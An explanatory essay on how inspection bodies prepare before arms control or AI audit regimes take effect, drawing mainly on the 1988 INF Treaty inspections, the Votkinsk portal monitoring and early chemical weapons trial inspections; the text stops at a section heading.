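# How inspection bodies prepare before an arms control or AI audit regime takes effect

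## What an inspection body needs before its first inspection

An inspection body checks on site whether a state or a company is keeping to an agreement or a law. It is one part of a verification regime, which is the rules, rights and bodies for checking compliance. Most experience with inspections comes from arms control. American and Soviet officers began counting each other's missiles on site in 1988, and international inspectors have been visiting nuclear and chemical plants for decades. Proposals for inspecting artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. They include inspections of compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the processing those chips perform, and model audits, in which an outsider checks a model or its developer's safety practices against a stated standard. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker,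 2023) reviews the nuclear record and concludes that, with a good deal of preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training are ones that arms controllers have managed before.

An inspection body needs months or years to recruit and train staff and write procedures, but its inspection rights begin on a fixed date and often run on deadlines of hours or days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms, lets one state demand a short-notice search of a site in another. Under the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the head of the inspectorate has one hour to acknowledge the request. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' warning of the location before the team lands, and it must let the inspectors onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival.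 That is too little time to recruit, train and equip a chemist. The same text lets a state ask, before it files a request, whether the inspectors can act at once, which suggests the drafters doubted that the inspectorate would always be ready.

Most of the work has to happen in the preparation period, between the decision to create the inspection body and the first day it may inspect.

### From signature to inspection

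Treaties pass through much the same stages. States negotiate a text, sign it and then ratify it, which usually means that each state's parliament approves the treaty and its government deposits a formal document saying so. When the treaty enters into force, it becomes legally binding and inspection rights can begin. The time between these stages varies enormously. According to FCDO (2022), a British Foreign Office blog post, the Chemical Weapons Convention took some twenty years of discussion and negotiation to reach a text in September 1992, and building the organisation took four years after the signing in January 1993. The INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, entered into force less than six months after it was signed.

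The inspection body next needs declarations, in which each inspected party states what it holds and where. Inspectors then make first visits, called baseline inspections, to confirm or correct each declaration so that later changes can be measured against it. On these visits they mostly count and measure. If a state declares 40 launchers at a base and the team finds 41, the record changes, and the 41st launcher has to be accounted for from then on.

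An inspectorate with a baseline to complete does its heaviest work first, so it needs its largest staff when it has the least experience. According to the history of the INF inspections on the Federation of American Scientists site, the heaviest work came first under that treaty, whose baseline had to fit between the 30th and the 90th day. Canada's *Factors Involved in Determining Verification Inspectorate Personnel and Resource Requirements* (1988), written during negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty, forecast that the number of inspectors would peak just after entry into force and level off only after about ten years.

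Routine inspections follow, at sites the parties have declared. Inspectors must prepare separately for challenge inspections, which a party requests because it suspects a violation and which may be at a site nobody declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only specially designated inspectors may carry out a challenge inspection, and no national of the accusing or accused state may join the team, so the pool has to be much larger than any one team. As of 2021, no state had requested one, although the chemical inspectors had stayed ready for more than two decades.

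A law also takes effect in stages. A legislature enacts it, companies' duties begin at a later date, and the regulator's power to demand documents, enter premises or impose fines may begin later still. Under the EU's AI Act, enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models began a year after the duties did. The regulator has a date to prepare for, though the legislature can postpone it, whereas a treaty organisation may be waiting for a government that has not decided whether to ratify.

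### Who does the inspecting

Under some agreements the parties inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Their inspectors can't be neutral, but each side can recruit them from its own armed forces, pay them from its own budget and begin training them without asking anyone. Each side must also prepare to host inspections, so it needs people ready to escort the other side's inspectors around its bases.

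Other agreements create a new body. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors answer to all the member states together. Usually, a temporary international body called a preparatory commission sets up the treaty organisation before the treaty enters into force. The mandate of the nuclear test ban's commission, recorded in the UN General Assembly resolutions on that treaty, covers a staffing plan, recruitment rules and the training of technical personnel. Because the organisation does not yet exist, a commission can run into everyday practical problems. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, describes a property developer who wanted a fifteen-year guarantee of occupancy for the headquarters in The Hague, which the commission had no way to give on the future organisation's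 behalf.

Governments can also give the task to an existing body, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons. Regulators that take on a new law and audit firms licensed under one are in the same position. Such bodies already have staff, premises and legal standing, which saves years, but their existing methods may not suit the new job. Baker notes that the IAEA's older system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though the weapons programmes involved all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

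### Staff, procedures, equipment and credibility

Every inspection body needs the same four things in place on the first day. The paper Canadian diplomats wrote nine years before the chemical weapons treaty took effect is still a useful guide to them, partly because the diplomats were frank about what they did not know.

An inspection body needs to hire staff first, since everything else depends on them. The paper broke the inspectors' work into 21 activities, from weighing items and taking samples to interviewing plant personnel and checking financial reports, and matched each with the skills it would take. It also discussed why a well-established expert would leave a good post for work that might prove "rather repetitive, boring and frustrating". One option was to borrow people temporarily from industry and research institutes, though a borrowed chemist would return home knowing other firms'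 secrets. An inspector roster, a list of trained people with other jobs who can be called up for an inspection, costs less but carries the same risk. Finding candidates is slow either way. The chemical inspectorate required at least a relevant degree and six years' professional experience for most posts, and at one count, according to Moss, it had rejected 244 of 342 applicants as inadequately qualified. If the right people are missing on the first day, the inspection may still look normal, but nobody on the team can tell whether a plant's records match its pipework, so the team accepts what the hosts say.

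Procedures specify who speaks for the team, how a sample is sealed, and what happens when a host refuses to open a door. Treaty texts leave much of this out. Canada's paper called for written operating procedures for many of the tasks, and an internal unit to approve them and to examine and certify inspectors. The standard test of a procedure is a mock inspection, a rehearsal under the real rules in which people play the inspectors and the inspected party. The Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions* describes American officers rehearsing at their own missile bases, with the mock Soviet team speaking Russian and making its requests only through the escorts' team chiefs and linguists. Such a rehearsal trains the hosts as much as the inspectors. Without tested procedures, the two sides may spend the first day at the gate arguing over what the treaty permits while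 the deadline approaches.

An inspectorate needs to arrange its equipment and transport before the first request arrives, or its inspectors will be delayed on the way to the site. Moss's account of the chemical inspectors suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Their instruments travelled in sealed packages costing 50,000 US dollars each at 1994 prices. The packages contained small reference samples of chemical weapons agents, and an inexpert customs search could upset the calibration, so the inspectors needed diplomatic immunity for their luggage. The planners considered keeping an aircraft on standby, but dropped the idea because of the cost after the Dutch airline KLM pointed out that they would need two, in case one broke down, as well as reserve crews. The commission settled for ordinary airlines and a standard equipment package, with the aim of reaching any site within 48 hours.

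Credibility is the hardest of the four to acquire in advance, because a body normally earns it by inspecting. If a body starts without it, the accused party can dismiss even a correct finding. A body can build some credibility beforehand by recruiting widely and on merit, publishing its methods, and treating every host alike in rehearsals. The Canadian drafters also suggested that the inspectorate could advise governments, on request, on safety in their chemical industries, which would give its staff practice and win it some goodwill. Doubts about fairness can outlast any single inspection. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, in which Sellström draws on his work as a UN inspector in both countries, still lists distrust among non-Western states and deficiencies in inspector training among the challenges ahead.

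### Managed access

Inspected parties have secrets unrelated to the suspected violation, and they will not join a regime that exposes those secrets. The usual solution is managed access, which places negotiated limits on inspectors' access so that they can check compliance while those secrets stay protected.

Suppose a state wrongly suspects that a pharmaceutical factory with a valuable production process is making nerve agent. Under the rules published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the hosts may clear papers off desks, log off computers and put a shroud over sensitive machinery. They may limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products, which keeps the production process secret. If the site has thirty similar buildings, they may let the inspectors choose a fixed number to enter, which protects most of the site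 but leaves a cheat no safe place to hide anything. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they covered up is innocent, for example by lifting part of the shroud.

Shrouding sensitive items works only if both sides have thought about it beforehand. Without rehearsal, a factory manager will cover too much and look guilty, or cover too little and reveal a trade secret, and an inspector cannot easily tell a reasonable shroud from an evasive one.

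### Preparing early and preparing late

There are good reasons not to start preparing as early as possible. Trained inspectors must be paid whether or not they inspect, and their skills fade. Instruments go out of date. The rules may change in the last round of bargaining, or the regime may never start. The test ban treaty's preparatory commission has been at work since 1996, with the aim that on-site inspections be operational upon entry into force (CTBTO, 2013), and the treaty is still not in force. A finance ministry can therefore reasonably decline to pay for inspectors before the regime has a start date.

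The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, tried to compromise by tying the second wave of hiring to the 65th ratification, which would start a 180-day countdown to entry into force. Its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) shows how little time this left. The 148 inspector trainees began their courses in January 1997, less than four months before the treaty took effect. On 11 April, with 18 days to go, the secretariat had filled 175 of its 229 posts. Sergei Batsanov, the commission's director of external relations, had complained that projects for the final six months needed serious and costly work in advance, when nobody knew which six months they would be. He suggested that governments ready to ratify should wait and deposit their documents together on an agreed day. A fixed date would have helped the planners at some risk to the treaty.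 Moss thinks waiting would have dismayed the treaty's supporters and given its opponents in the US Senate time to organise, and he is probably right.

Late preparation carries a different risk. An inspectorate that botches its first inspection, or passes a site that later turns out to be in violation, gives every reluctant party a reason to stop cooperating. It seems less clear how long the damage lasts. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that governments greatly strengthened the system because Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite inspections. But the agency that failed in Iraq was already established, and its member states had reasons to keep it. A new body that fails its first inspection might not get the chance to reform.

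Some preparation is cheap enough to do early, whatever the political outcome. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international panel that worked on monitoring for a nuclear test ban when there was little or no political interest in one. Ola Dahlman, one of its chairmen, concluded that the scientific and technical groundwork need not wait for political negotiations. For the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Patton, Philippe and Mian (2019) propose starting with a small support unit and a technical advisory body, which would grow into an inspectorate if a nuclear-armed state decides to join. Baker similarly advises building an initial, incomplete system for AI, with the legal authority to expand quickly. These schemes reduce waste, but they do not supply the trained teams that baseline inspections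 need in the first weeks, and somebody still has to decide when to hire them.

The bodies that have prepared for a first inspection, or are preparing now, range from a US military agency that had five months to get ready to AI regulators that are recruiting while the technology they oversee changes. We can compare them by asking the same questions about each. How long did the body have, and did it know the date? Whom did it hire, and from where? What did it rehearse, and who played the other side? What problems did the rehearsals expose, and did anyone fix them in time? If a real inspection followed, how well did the body perform?

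## The On-Site Inspection Agency, 1988: five months to prepare for the INF Treaty

President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, five weeks after he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The agency had five and a half months to prepare to inspect Soviet missile bases, though its staff initially thought they might have less than three. Its first inspectors flew to Moscow on 1 July. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) is the fullest account of this period. Harahan completed it in 1993 as the agency's historian, and it is also available on the Federation of American Scientists website.

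The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the first 60 days of inspections, the agency could send teams to 130 declared sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and it had to escort Soviet teams around 31 American sites in six countries. Its inspectors would also watch Soviet crews destroy the missiles, confirm that bases had closed, carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year and keep a permanent watch outside one missile factory. Harahan reports early estimates that the agency would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

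### Almost no experience to draw on

American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years, with little success. Treaties on Antarctica and outer space allowed some, but not on the home territory of either superpower. The closest precedent was the Stockholm Document, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 European states agreed to in September 1986. It let a state send four officers to inspect another state's large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. Each NATO or Warsaw Pact state could make only one such inspection of the opposing alliance a year.

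In 1987, the first year of the arrangement, the parties carried out five inspections in total, including one by the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 in its first full year. A few officers had therefore learned what it was like to inspect as guests of the other side, but no American official had ever visited the Soviet missile sites on the new list or counted what was in them.

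### A separate agency inside the Pentagon

Planning began just before the signing. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a small task force, and ten people under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel started work in early December 1987. Daniel later recalled that they had no money, no staff for a new agency and no structure, only the concept in the treaty.

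Their most urgent decision was whether to put the inspectorate in the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency or the Defense Department. The agency already led the policy work on the treaty's disputes commission, but it had only 188 people and a budget of 29 million dollars, while Defense had 3.3 million people. According to the account on the Federation of American Scientists site, the task force judged that Defense could have an inspectorate running within 90 days, by 1 April, when it expected the Senate to approve the treaty. The arms control agency would probably have had to borrow Defense staff for up to three years. The service chiefs' unease about Soviet inspectors walking around their bases also favoured the Pentagon. Officials from the State Department and the arms control agency objected because they wanted a larger role in carrying out the treaty, but the National Security Council's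 working group sided with Daniel.

The next argument was over whether the inspectorate should be independent within Defense or part of the existing Defense Nuclear Agency. Daniel and the senior officers around him thought it had to be independent because it would compete with established agencies for people, money and equipment. But the inspectorate needed 200 inspectors, 200 escorts and 200 aircrew quickly, and an existing agency already had the supply and management systems to support them. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, the arguments for using an existing agency were substantial. In January the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs chose a separate agency, with the Defense Nuclear Agency providing its logistics. The departments that had lost the earlier argument received senior posts. The arms control agency supplied the principal deputy director,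 who had helped negotiate the treaty, and the State Department supplied another deputy. The FBI supplied a third, for counterintelligence.

Because it was independent, the new agency was seriously short of staff within weeks, especially in support and logistics, where the advocates of the Defense Nuclear Agency had expected trouble. Workweeks of 60 to 70 hours were normal that spring.

### Judgement in place of procedures

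The first 40 officers and enlisted personnel, with two civilians, reported for work on 8 February in a large vacant office at the US Coast Guard's headquarters in Washington. Some experts predicted that the treaty would enter into force by 1 April, so inspections might begin on 1 May, less than 90 days after the staff arrived. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 27 May, which gave the staff two extra months that they could not have planned on.

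Their director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had started a week earlier. He spoke Russian and French, had been army attaché in Moscow and had headed the US military liaison mission in Berlin. His main decision was to put choosing team chiefs ahead of writing procedures. A team inside the Soviet Union would have no direct contact with Washington and would have to settle treaty questions on the spot. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*, Lajoie says he knew there was no time for a full training programme or well-developed procedures. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he said.

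He interviewed and chose the first 20 team chiefs himself. Most had at least 15 years of service and an advanced degree, spoke Russian, and had commanded small units. He wanted people who knew the Soviet environment, but he valued judgement more. The chiefs then helped test and select the linguists, deputies and inspectors who would travel with them.

The treaty determined part of the agency's staffing plan by limiting a baseline team to ten people and the list of approved inspectors to 200, enough for 20 full teams. Each team had a chief, a deputy, at least two linguists and several specialists, many of whom knew missile operations. By mid-March, five weeks after the staff moved in, the agency had identified all 200 inspectors and 50 escorts.

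A civilian inspectorate could hardly have recruited so fast. The American armed forces already employed Russian linguists, former attachés and officers from missile battalions, so the agency didn't have to persuade specialists such as chemists to leave jobs in industry. The services still had to agree to release their people, and one naval commander worked almost full-time on getting that agreement. A later act of Congress, published on govinfo (2019), calls for a database of people with the language and technical skills to inspect under any future arms control treaty.

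The agency relied on judgement but also trained its recruits. Most took an initial course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior policy officials, and the linguists took an intensive Russian course. Two colonels who would escort Soviet teams visited every treaty site in the United States to check the official diagrams. A naval commander used the treaty's list of permitted equipment to put together a standard kit that would survive a Siberian winter, and wrote standard methods for measuring each type of missile.

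Transport took longer to arrange. Once a visiting team named the site it wanted to see, the hosts had nine hours to get the team there. Scheduled commercial flights were too slow because American missile sites were spread over five European countries, and leasing a fleet of aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year. On 6 April, the head of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command agreed to provide the transport, and the first rehearsal took place the next day.

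### Talks on compasses and aircraft

The treaty's negotiators had deliberately left many practical matters for the two governments to settle after the signing. Delegations led by Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, General Major Vladimir Medvedev, held technical talks of about a week each in Moscow in March, Washington in April and Vienna in May. According to Harahan, they resolved more than 100 issues, 46 of them in Moscow.

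Many of the issues were small. An inspector could carry a notebook, paper, something to write with, a torch and a hand-held compass. Without an agreement on compasses, the first team to bring one could have been delayed at Moscow airport by an argument over whether it was spying equipment. All teams would use the same types of weighing and measuring equipment, so that neither side could blame a disputed measurement on the other's tools. The delegations agreed on how inspection aircraft would land and refuel, and dealt with radio call signs and lodging for the crews. A separate conference in April produced standard formats for the messages that would announce each team.

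The talks also revealed that the Soviets read parts of the treaty more narrowly than the Americans did. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags* described the disputes as Soviet attempts to restrict American inspectors more than the treaty allowed. The Senate put off its final debate until the two foreign ministers had dealt with them. On 12 May, negotiators in Geneva signed notes clarifying nine points, and the notes became part of the official treaty documents. One point was which missile stages and pieces of equipment were the smallest items inspectors could look for. Inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was big enough to hold such an item.

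Some US officials did not understand why Soviet officers had raised such technical matters, and suspected they wanted to look tough to their superiors. The disagreement did less harm in May, when ministers could deal with it, than it would have done in July at the gate of a Soviet base, where a team chief would have been unable to contact Washington.

The treaty's joint commission for resolving disputes first met in June and agreed to apply the procedures from the talks "provisionally", according to the Federation of American Scientists text. The two governments did not formalize the procedures in a memorandum until December 1989, so provisional rules governed the whole baseline period, apparently without much difficulty.

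### The mock inspections

In early March, Lajoie asked Colonel Ronald Forest, the chief of the escort division and a former commander of a Pershing missile battalion, to plan a mock baseline inspection of every American site. The exercise would involve hundreds of inspectors and escorts and several thousand people who worked with the missiles. Forest and four other officers prepared a schedule and an evaluation system in three weeks.

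As the first mock inspection approached, Forest and the agency's director of operations, Colonel Robert McConnell, advised Lajoie to postpone it. Several team chiefs could not take part, and there were problems with logistics and coordination between the services. Lajoie refused. The Senate's foreign relations committee had approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on 30 March, and he thought the full Senate might follow within weeks. In hindsight, a short delay would have been safe, but he could not have known that, and rehearsing early with some people missing at least left time to fix what went wrong. The mock inspection began on 7 April at Greenham Common, a cruise missile base in England.

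The mock inspectors spoke Russian, used the site diagrams from the treaty's data annex and followed the treaty's protocols. They usually went over the whole site twice, always accompanied by escorts. Exercise controllers criticised each run afterwards. Later exercises also tested military aircraft, the agency's new communications networks, security measures and a 24-hour operations centre in Washington.

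Harahan gives the length of the exercise as a month in one place and six weeks in another. His dated schedule is closer to a month, with 20 runs between 7 April and 10 May, just under five weeks, and two more on 7 and 9 June, one of them a second visit to the Comiso base in Italy. The schedule names only 21 places, although Harahan writes that all 31 declared sites took part. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, the Soviet teams that came that summer also made 31 baseline inspections at 21 places, so several declared sites probably shared a location.

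By the end, nearly all the inspectors and escorts had been through at least one mock inspection, except for the teams that would watch the missile factories. McConnell had told the team chiefs to "get it right the first time", but Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, thought the exercise was worthwhile because of the mistakes. He also valued having inspectors and hosts meet with the treaty in hand, because it showed people at the bases what the Soviet visitors would be like. His most specific lesson was that the agency owned almost nothing an inspection needed, so it had to persuade air bases, army depots, transport units and security staff to work together and to treat inspectors the same way at every site. The US European Command learned for the first time how much an inspection would disrupt its ordinary operations.

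Lajoie called the mock inspections "the most useful training that had been done", and McConnell saw them as a turning point. Their praise is somewhat weaker evidence because both men had run the exercise and were talking to their own agency's historian about a year later. They mentioned few specific faults that a controller found and someone then fixed.

In June, the Pentagon flew American and Soviet reporters to Redstone Arsenal in Alabama for a public demonstration that had taken more than a week to prepare. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reports that Lajoie told them the agency was "about as ready as we could expect" for something nobody had tried.

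The agency had rehearsed inspections at American sites, with Americans playing both inspectors and escorts, and the Soviets had also trained at home. This suited the escorts, who practised at the bases where they would work. The inspectors bound for the Soviet Union learned the treaty and the routine, but they could not learn how a Soviet base commander would behave, what his buildings looked like or which Russian words he used for his equipment. The officers who would lead those teams found the mock inspections useful but still felt uncertain, and they grew more tense as July approached.

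Lieutenant Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, was still very apprehensive after taking part in two mock inspections. She told Harahan's interviewers that she expected to run out of technical vocabulary, and that her team, the third to enter the Soviet Union, did not really know what had happened to the first two. Her language training proved adequate, and the hosts were less formal than she expected. The hard parts were the hot bus journeys, the long waits at airports and the tiredness towards the end of the summer. A one-day mock inspection at an American base was unlikely to reveal these difficulties, but she could have learned about the hosts from a debriefing of the first two teams.

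### One inspection, step by step

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and the two governments exchanged updated declarations that day. The United States listed 2,332 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty, and the Soviet Union listed 5,439. Inspectors could start checking these figures thirty days later. Some proposals for AI would similarly have inspectors check a declared stock of chips.

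Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first American team, with Lajoie as a member. Sixteen hours before they were due in Moscow, Washington sent a message giving their names, their arrival time and the time when Kelley would announce which site he wanted to inspect, but not the site itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, the team flew from Frankfurt on 1 July, met its Soviet escorts at the airport and passed through customs. From then on, the escorts decided how the Americans travelled and where they slept and ate.

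After a compulsory wait of at least four hours, Kelley named Rechitsa, a base in Byelorussia for the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads. The Soviet escorts had nine hours to get him there and met the deadline, travelling by air and then by bus. The base commander briefed the team for about an hour, using a diagram that showed where the missiles, launchers and support equipment were and how many of each to expect. He also warned them about hazards on the site.

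The inspection began at one minute past midnight Greenwich time on 2 July, which was about four in the morning at the base. Kelley's team could stay for 24 hours and search the entire site, including the inside of anything large enough to hold a treaty item. It finished in about eight hours. Kelley then wrote a report in English and Russian with the linguists and other inspectors. Kelley and the Soviet escort leader signed two copies, one for each side.

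According to the Federation of American Scientists text, the report had to be "factual". It recorded the type of inspection, the site and the numbers of missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment that the team had seen. Committees of the National Security Council in Washington, not Kelley, decided whether the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty. This helps explain how the agency managed with such short training, since a good officer can learn to count and measure missiles in a few months. An inspector who has to judge a chemical plant's purpose needs to have had a scientific career.

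### Sixty days of baseline inspections

By 5 July, ten American teams were at work, and by the end of the month they had completed about 50 inspections. US Air Force planes flew in and out of Moscow every day and to Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia every other day. A returning team received new briefings at its base in Germany or Japan and soon went back to the Soviet Union. By 29 August, the Americans had carried out 114 inspections covering 129 of the 130 declared Soviet sites, including 79 missile bases. The remaining site was the missile factory at Votkinsk, which a permanent team was already monitoring.

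The two sides' inspectors recorded 7,681 treaty items, compared with 7,771 in the declarations of 1 June. The totals could differ because Votkinsk had no baseline inspection and Soviet crews had begun destroying missiles on 22 July. During the same weeks, a special American team measured a randomly chosen missile and launcher from each Soviet system, and its measurements became the standard for all later American inspections. The first baseline teams therefore went out before anyone had independently checked the dimensions in the treaty's data.

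The American escorts faced a demanding test on the first evening, when a Soviet airliner landed at Travis Air Force Base in California with 72 inspectors on board. Fifty of them formed five teams, which chose sites in San Diego, Arizona, Utah and Colorado. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all five teams were back at Travis 24 hours after the inspections began. Every site they chose had hosted a mock inspection in April or May, which is better evidence that the rehearsals were useful than praise from the officers who organised them.

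Both governments said the baseline period had gone very well. They had good reason to say so in public, because they were still negotiating over long-range missiles, but the inspectors' private experience seems to have been similar. McKenna found that her hosts went out of their way to show the team everything. The summer was a severe test of the agency's transport, language skills and endurance, but because the hosts were so cooperative, it provided little evidence of how a team would have coped with a base commander who was hiding something.

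### The watch at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Inspectors could not measure this difference from outside the canister.

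The negotiators solved this with portal monitoring, a continuous watch on the factory's exits. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant, patrol its perimeter and examine every railcar large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. They could have a canister opened eight times a year. For the other canisters, the United States planned to use CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that would measure the missile's second stage through the canister wall. The Soviet Union received the same rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

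No country had ever allowed this kind of monitoring at an arms factory. Lajoie set up a separate directorate for it in February 1988 under two colonels, Douglas Englund and George Connell, both fluent in Russian and former attachés in Moscow. They prepared through negotiations and site visits because the mock inspections largely left out the portal teams. In April, Connell took a Soviet delegation to Magna and then to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to see a full-scale model of the equipment intended for Votkinsk. Two weeks later, he and Englund toured the Votkinsk site and watched a test of the railway scales, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

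The start was smooth but somewhat improvised. An advance party of five arrived on 21 June to survey the site and book hotel rooms. Englund followed on 2 July with the rest of a team of 24, and they began patrolling the 4.7-kilometre perimeter that day. They worked in shifts from a temporary Soviet building, commuted by bus from a hotel 15 kilometres away and measured railcars by hand.

The permanent staff had not yet arrived. The government had decided to hire a contractor for the technical work to limit the number of government employees, but it awarded the contract to Hughes Technical Services only in June, after the treaty had entered into force. Trained inspection teams filled in for the first six weeks, rotating every 15 days. The Hughes employees began arriving in mid-August and completed their training on site in mid-September. Their manager had chosen them much as Lajoie chose his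 team chiefs. In the Los Angeles Times article *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union*, he said he could have found better technicians, but at the expense of personality.

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was very late. In January 1988, the portal monitoring equipment was still in research, development and procurement. By June 1989, the inspectors had working traffic gates, closed-circuit television and infrared sensors, but the United States had not yet delivered CargoScan, and Soviet engineers had not finished the building for it. Soviet officials also had to approve the technical documents, and later the operating procedures. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the complexity of some instruments had caused delays, and that the United States had sometimes opted for technological "overkill".

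American technicians finished installing the X-ray machine in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not agreed that the machine was ready for use. Both sides left the railcar under constant watch in a shelter in the American compound while their governments considered the problem.

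On the evening of 9 March, the Soviets announced that they were moving the missile out. Peterson protested that they had denied the United States a treaty right. His team took photographs, and the Soviets opened the canister at his request. Two more missiles left that day with only a manual inspection. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level protest the treaty had produced. Each government then sent experts to Votkinsk. The Federation of American Scientists text reports that in five days they agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the treaty. By the end of March 1990, almost 21 months after the watch began, the inspectors were scanning railcars.

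Lifflander (2015), in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, looked back on the affair as an example of superpower cooperation. That seems generous, since three missiles left unscanned during the dispute, though the two sides did settle it quickly once they sent people who understood the machine.

The lack of rehearsal explains only a small part of this. It hardly affected the first weeks, when inspectors patrolled and used tape measures under commanders who knew the country well. The long delay occurred because a machine was unfinished when the treaty was signed, and because the hosts had to construct a building and approve each step. More mock inspections at American bases would not have changed either problem.

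A joint trial of the X-ray machine in 1989 might well have settled the questions behind the dispute of February and March 1990 before a missile was waiting on the track. The two sides had to agree on where to keep the tapes, who would operate what and how to stay clear of the X-rays. Such questions come up as soon as two teams try to run a machine together, but the Soviet delegation at Albuquerque had only looked at a model. Soviet officials might have found other objections, but the experts needed only five days to settle the ones they raised.

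## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1988–1997: trial inspections and a preparatory commission

In 1988, governments negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in Geneva began rehearsing inspections with an unfinished draft, unlike the American officers who rehearsed that year under a treaty Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed. The final text was almost four years away, so the negotiators could still rewrite a rule that failed in practice. After governments signed the convention in January 1993, a preparatory commission spent more than four years building the inspectorate without knowing when the convention would enter into force.

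Chemical inspectors have a harder job than missile inspectors, because an ingredient of nerve agent may also be an ordinary industrial product that private companies make. In the late 1980s nobody knew how many people the work would take. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) concluded that an inspectorate's resource needs were very hard to estimate without trial inspections at existing plants.

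### Trial inspections at chemical plants

In 1988 the negotiating governments worked out a common outline for national trial inspections, in which a country had its own experts inspect one of its plants under the draft treaty's rules. The draft sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covered warfare agents and closely related chemicals, Schedule 2 covered ingredients with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covered ingredients that industry uses in bulk.

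The United States held its trial in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia that made a Schedule 2 chemical used in flame retardants. The new On-Site Inspection Agency helped manage the trial. The American report is among the papers of the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. Two of the six inspectors concentrated on the production records, tracing the main ingredient from delivery to finished product and then comparing the result with the reactor's daily log. The others measured vessels, interviewed operators and told plant staff which samples to take, including wipes from walls and beams that might carry traces of earlier production.

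The inspectors found several discrepancies, all with innocent explanations. For example, a batch begun in one year and finished in the next had distorted the annual totals, and some of the equipment did not match the engineering diagrams. The visit lasted two and a half days, but the whole exercise took more than 62 working days, including a preliminary visit, a written agreement with the plant and 30 days to write the report. Planners needed figures like these to work out how many inspectors to hire.

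West Germany held its trial the same month, at a plant that made one Schedule 2 chemical for a few weeks a year and about 30 other products the rest of the time. Five inspectors had one day to inspect it. The company was willing to prove how much of the chemical it had made, but it wanted to hide its reaction temperatures and pressures and the names of its customers. The two sides had settled most of this during a visit 16 days earlier. The managers covered the names on invoices and delivery records, and after reading the documents, the inspectors left them locked up at the plant.

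The Germans also found a way to look for warfare agents without studying the company's products closely. The inspectors combined their samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. According to the managers, none of the samples contained these, so finding one would have required an explanation. The inspectors found no trace of a Schedule 1 chemical in the mixture.

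The German report acknowledged that a company with a large complex could make the same chemical in another unit that the inspectors never visited. Checking the records worked because a big firm keeps so many connected documents that it would struggle to falsify them all consistently, but the German experts did not think this held for small firms.

Both trials were friendly. Akzo supplied two of the six American inspectors, knew the date three weeks ahead and adjusted its schedule so that the chemical would be in production. Nobody planted a false record for the team to find. The trials were good evidence that an honest company could show that it was complying in a few days without revealing its secrets, but almost no evidence that inspectors would catch a dishonest one.

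### Britain's practice challenge inspections

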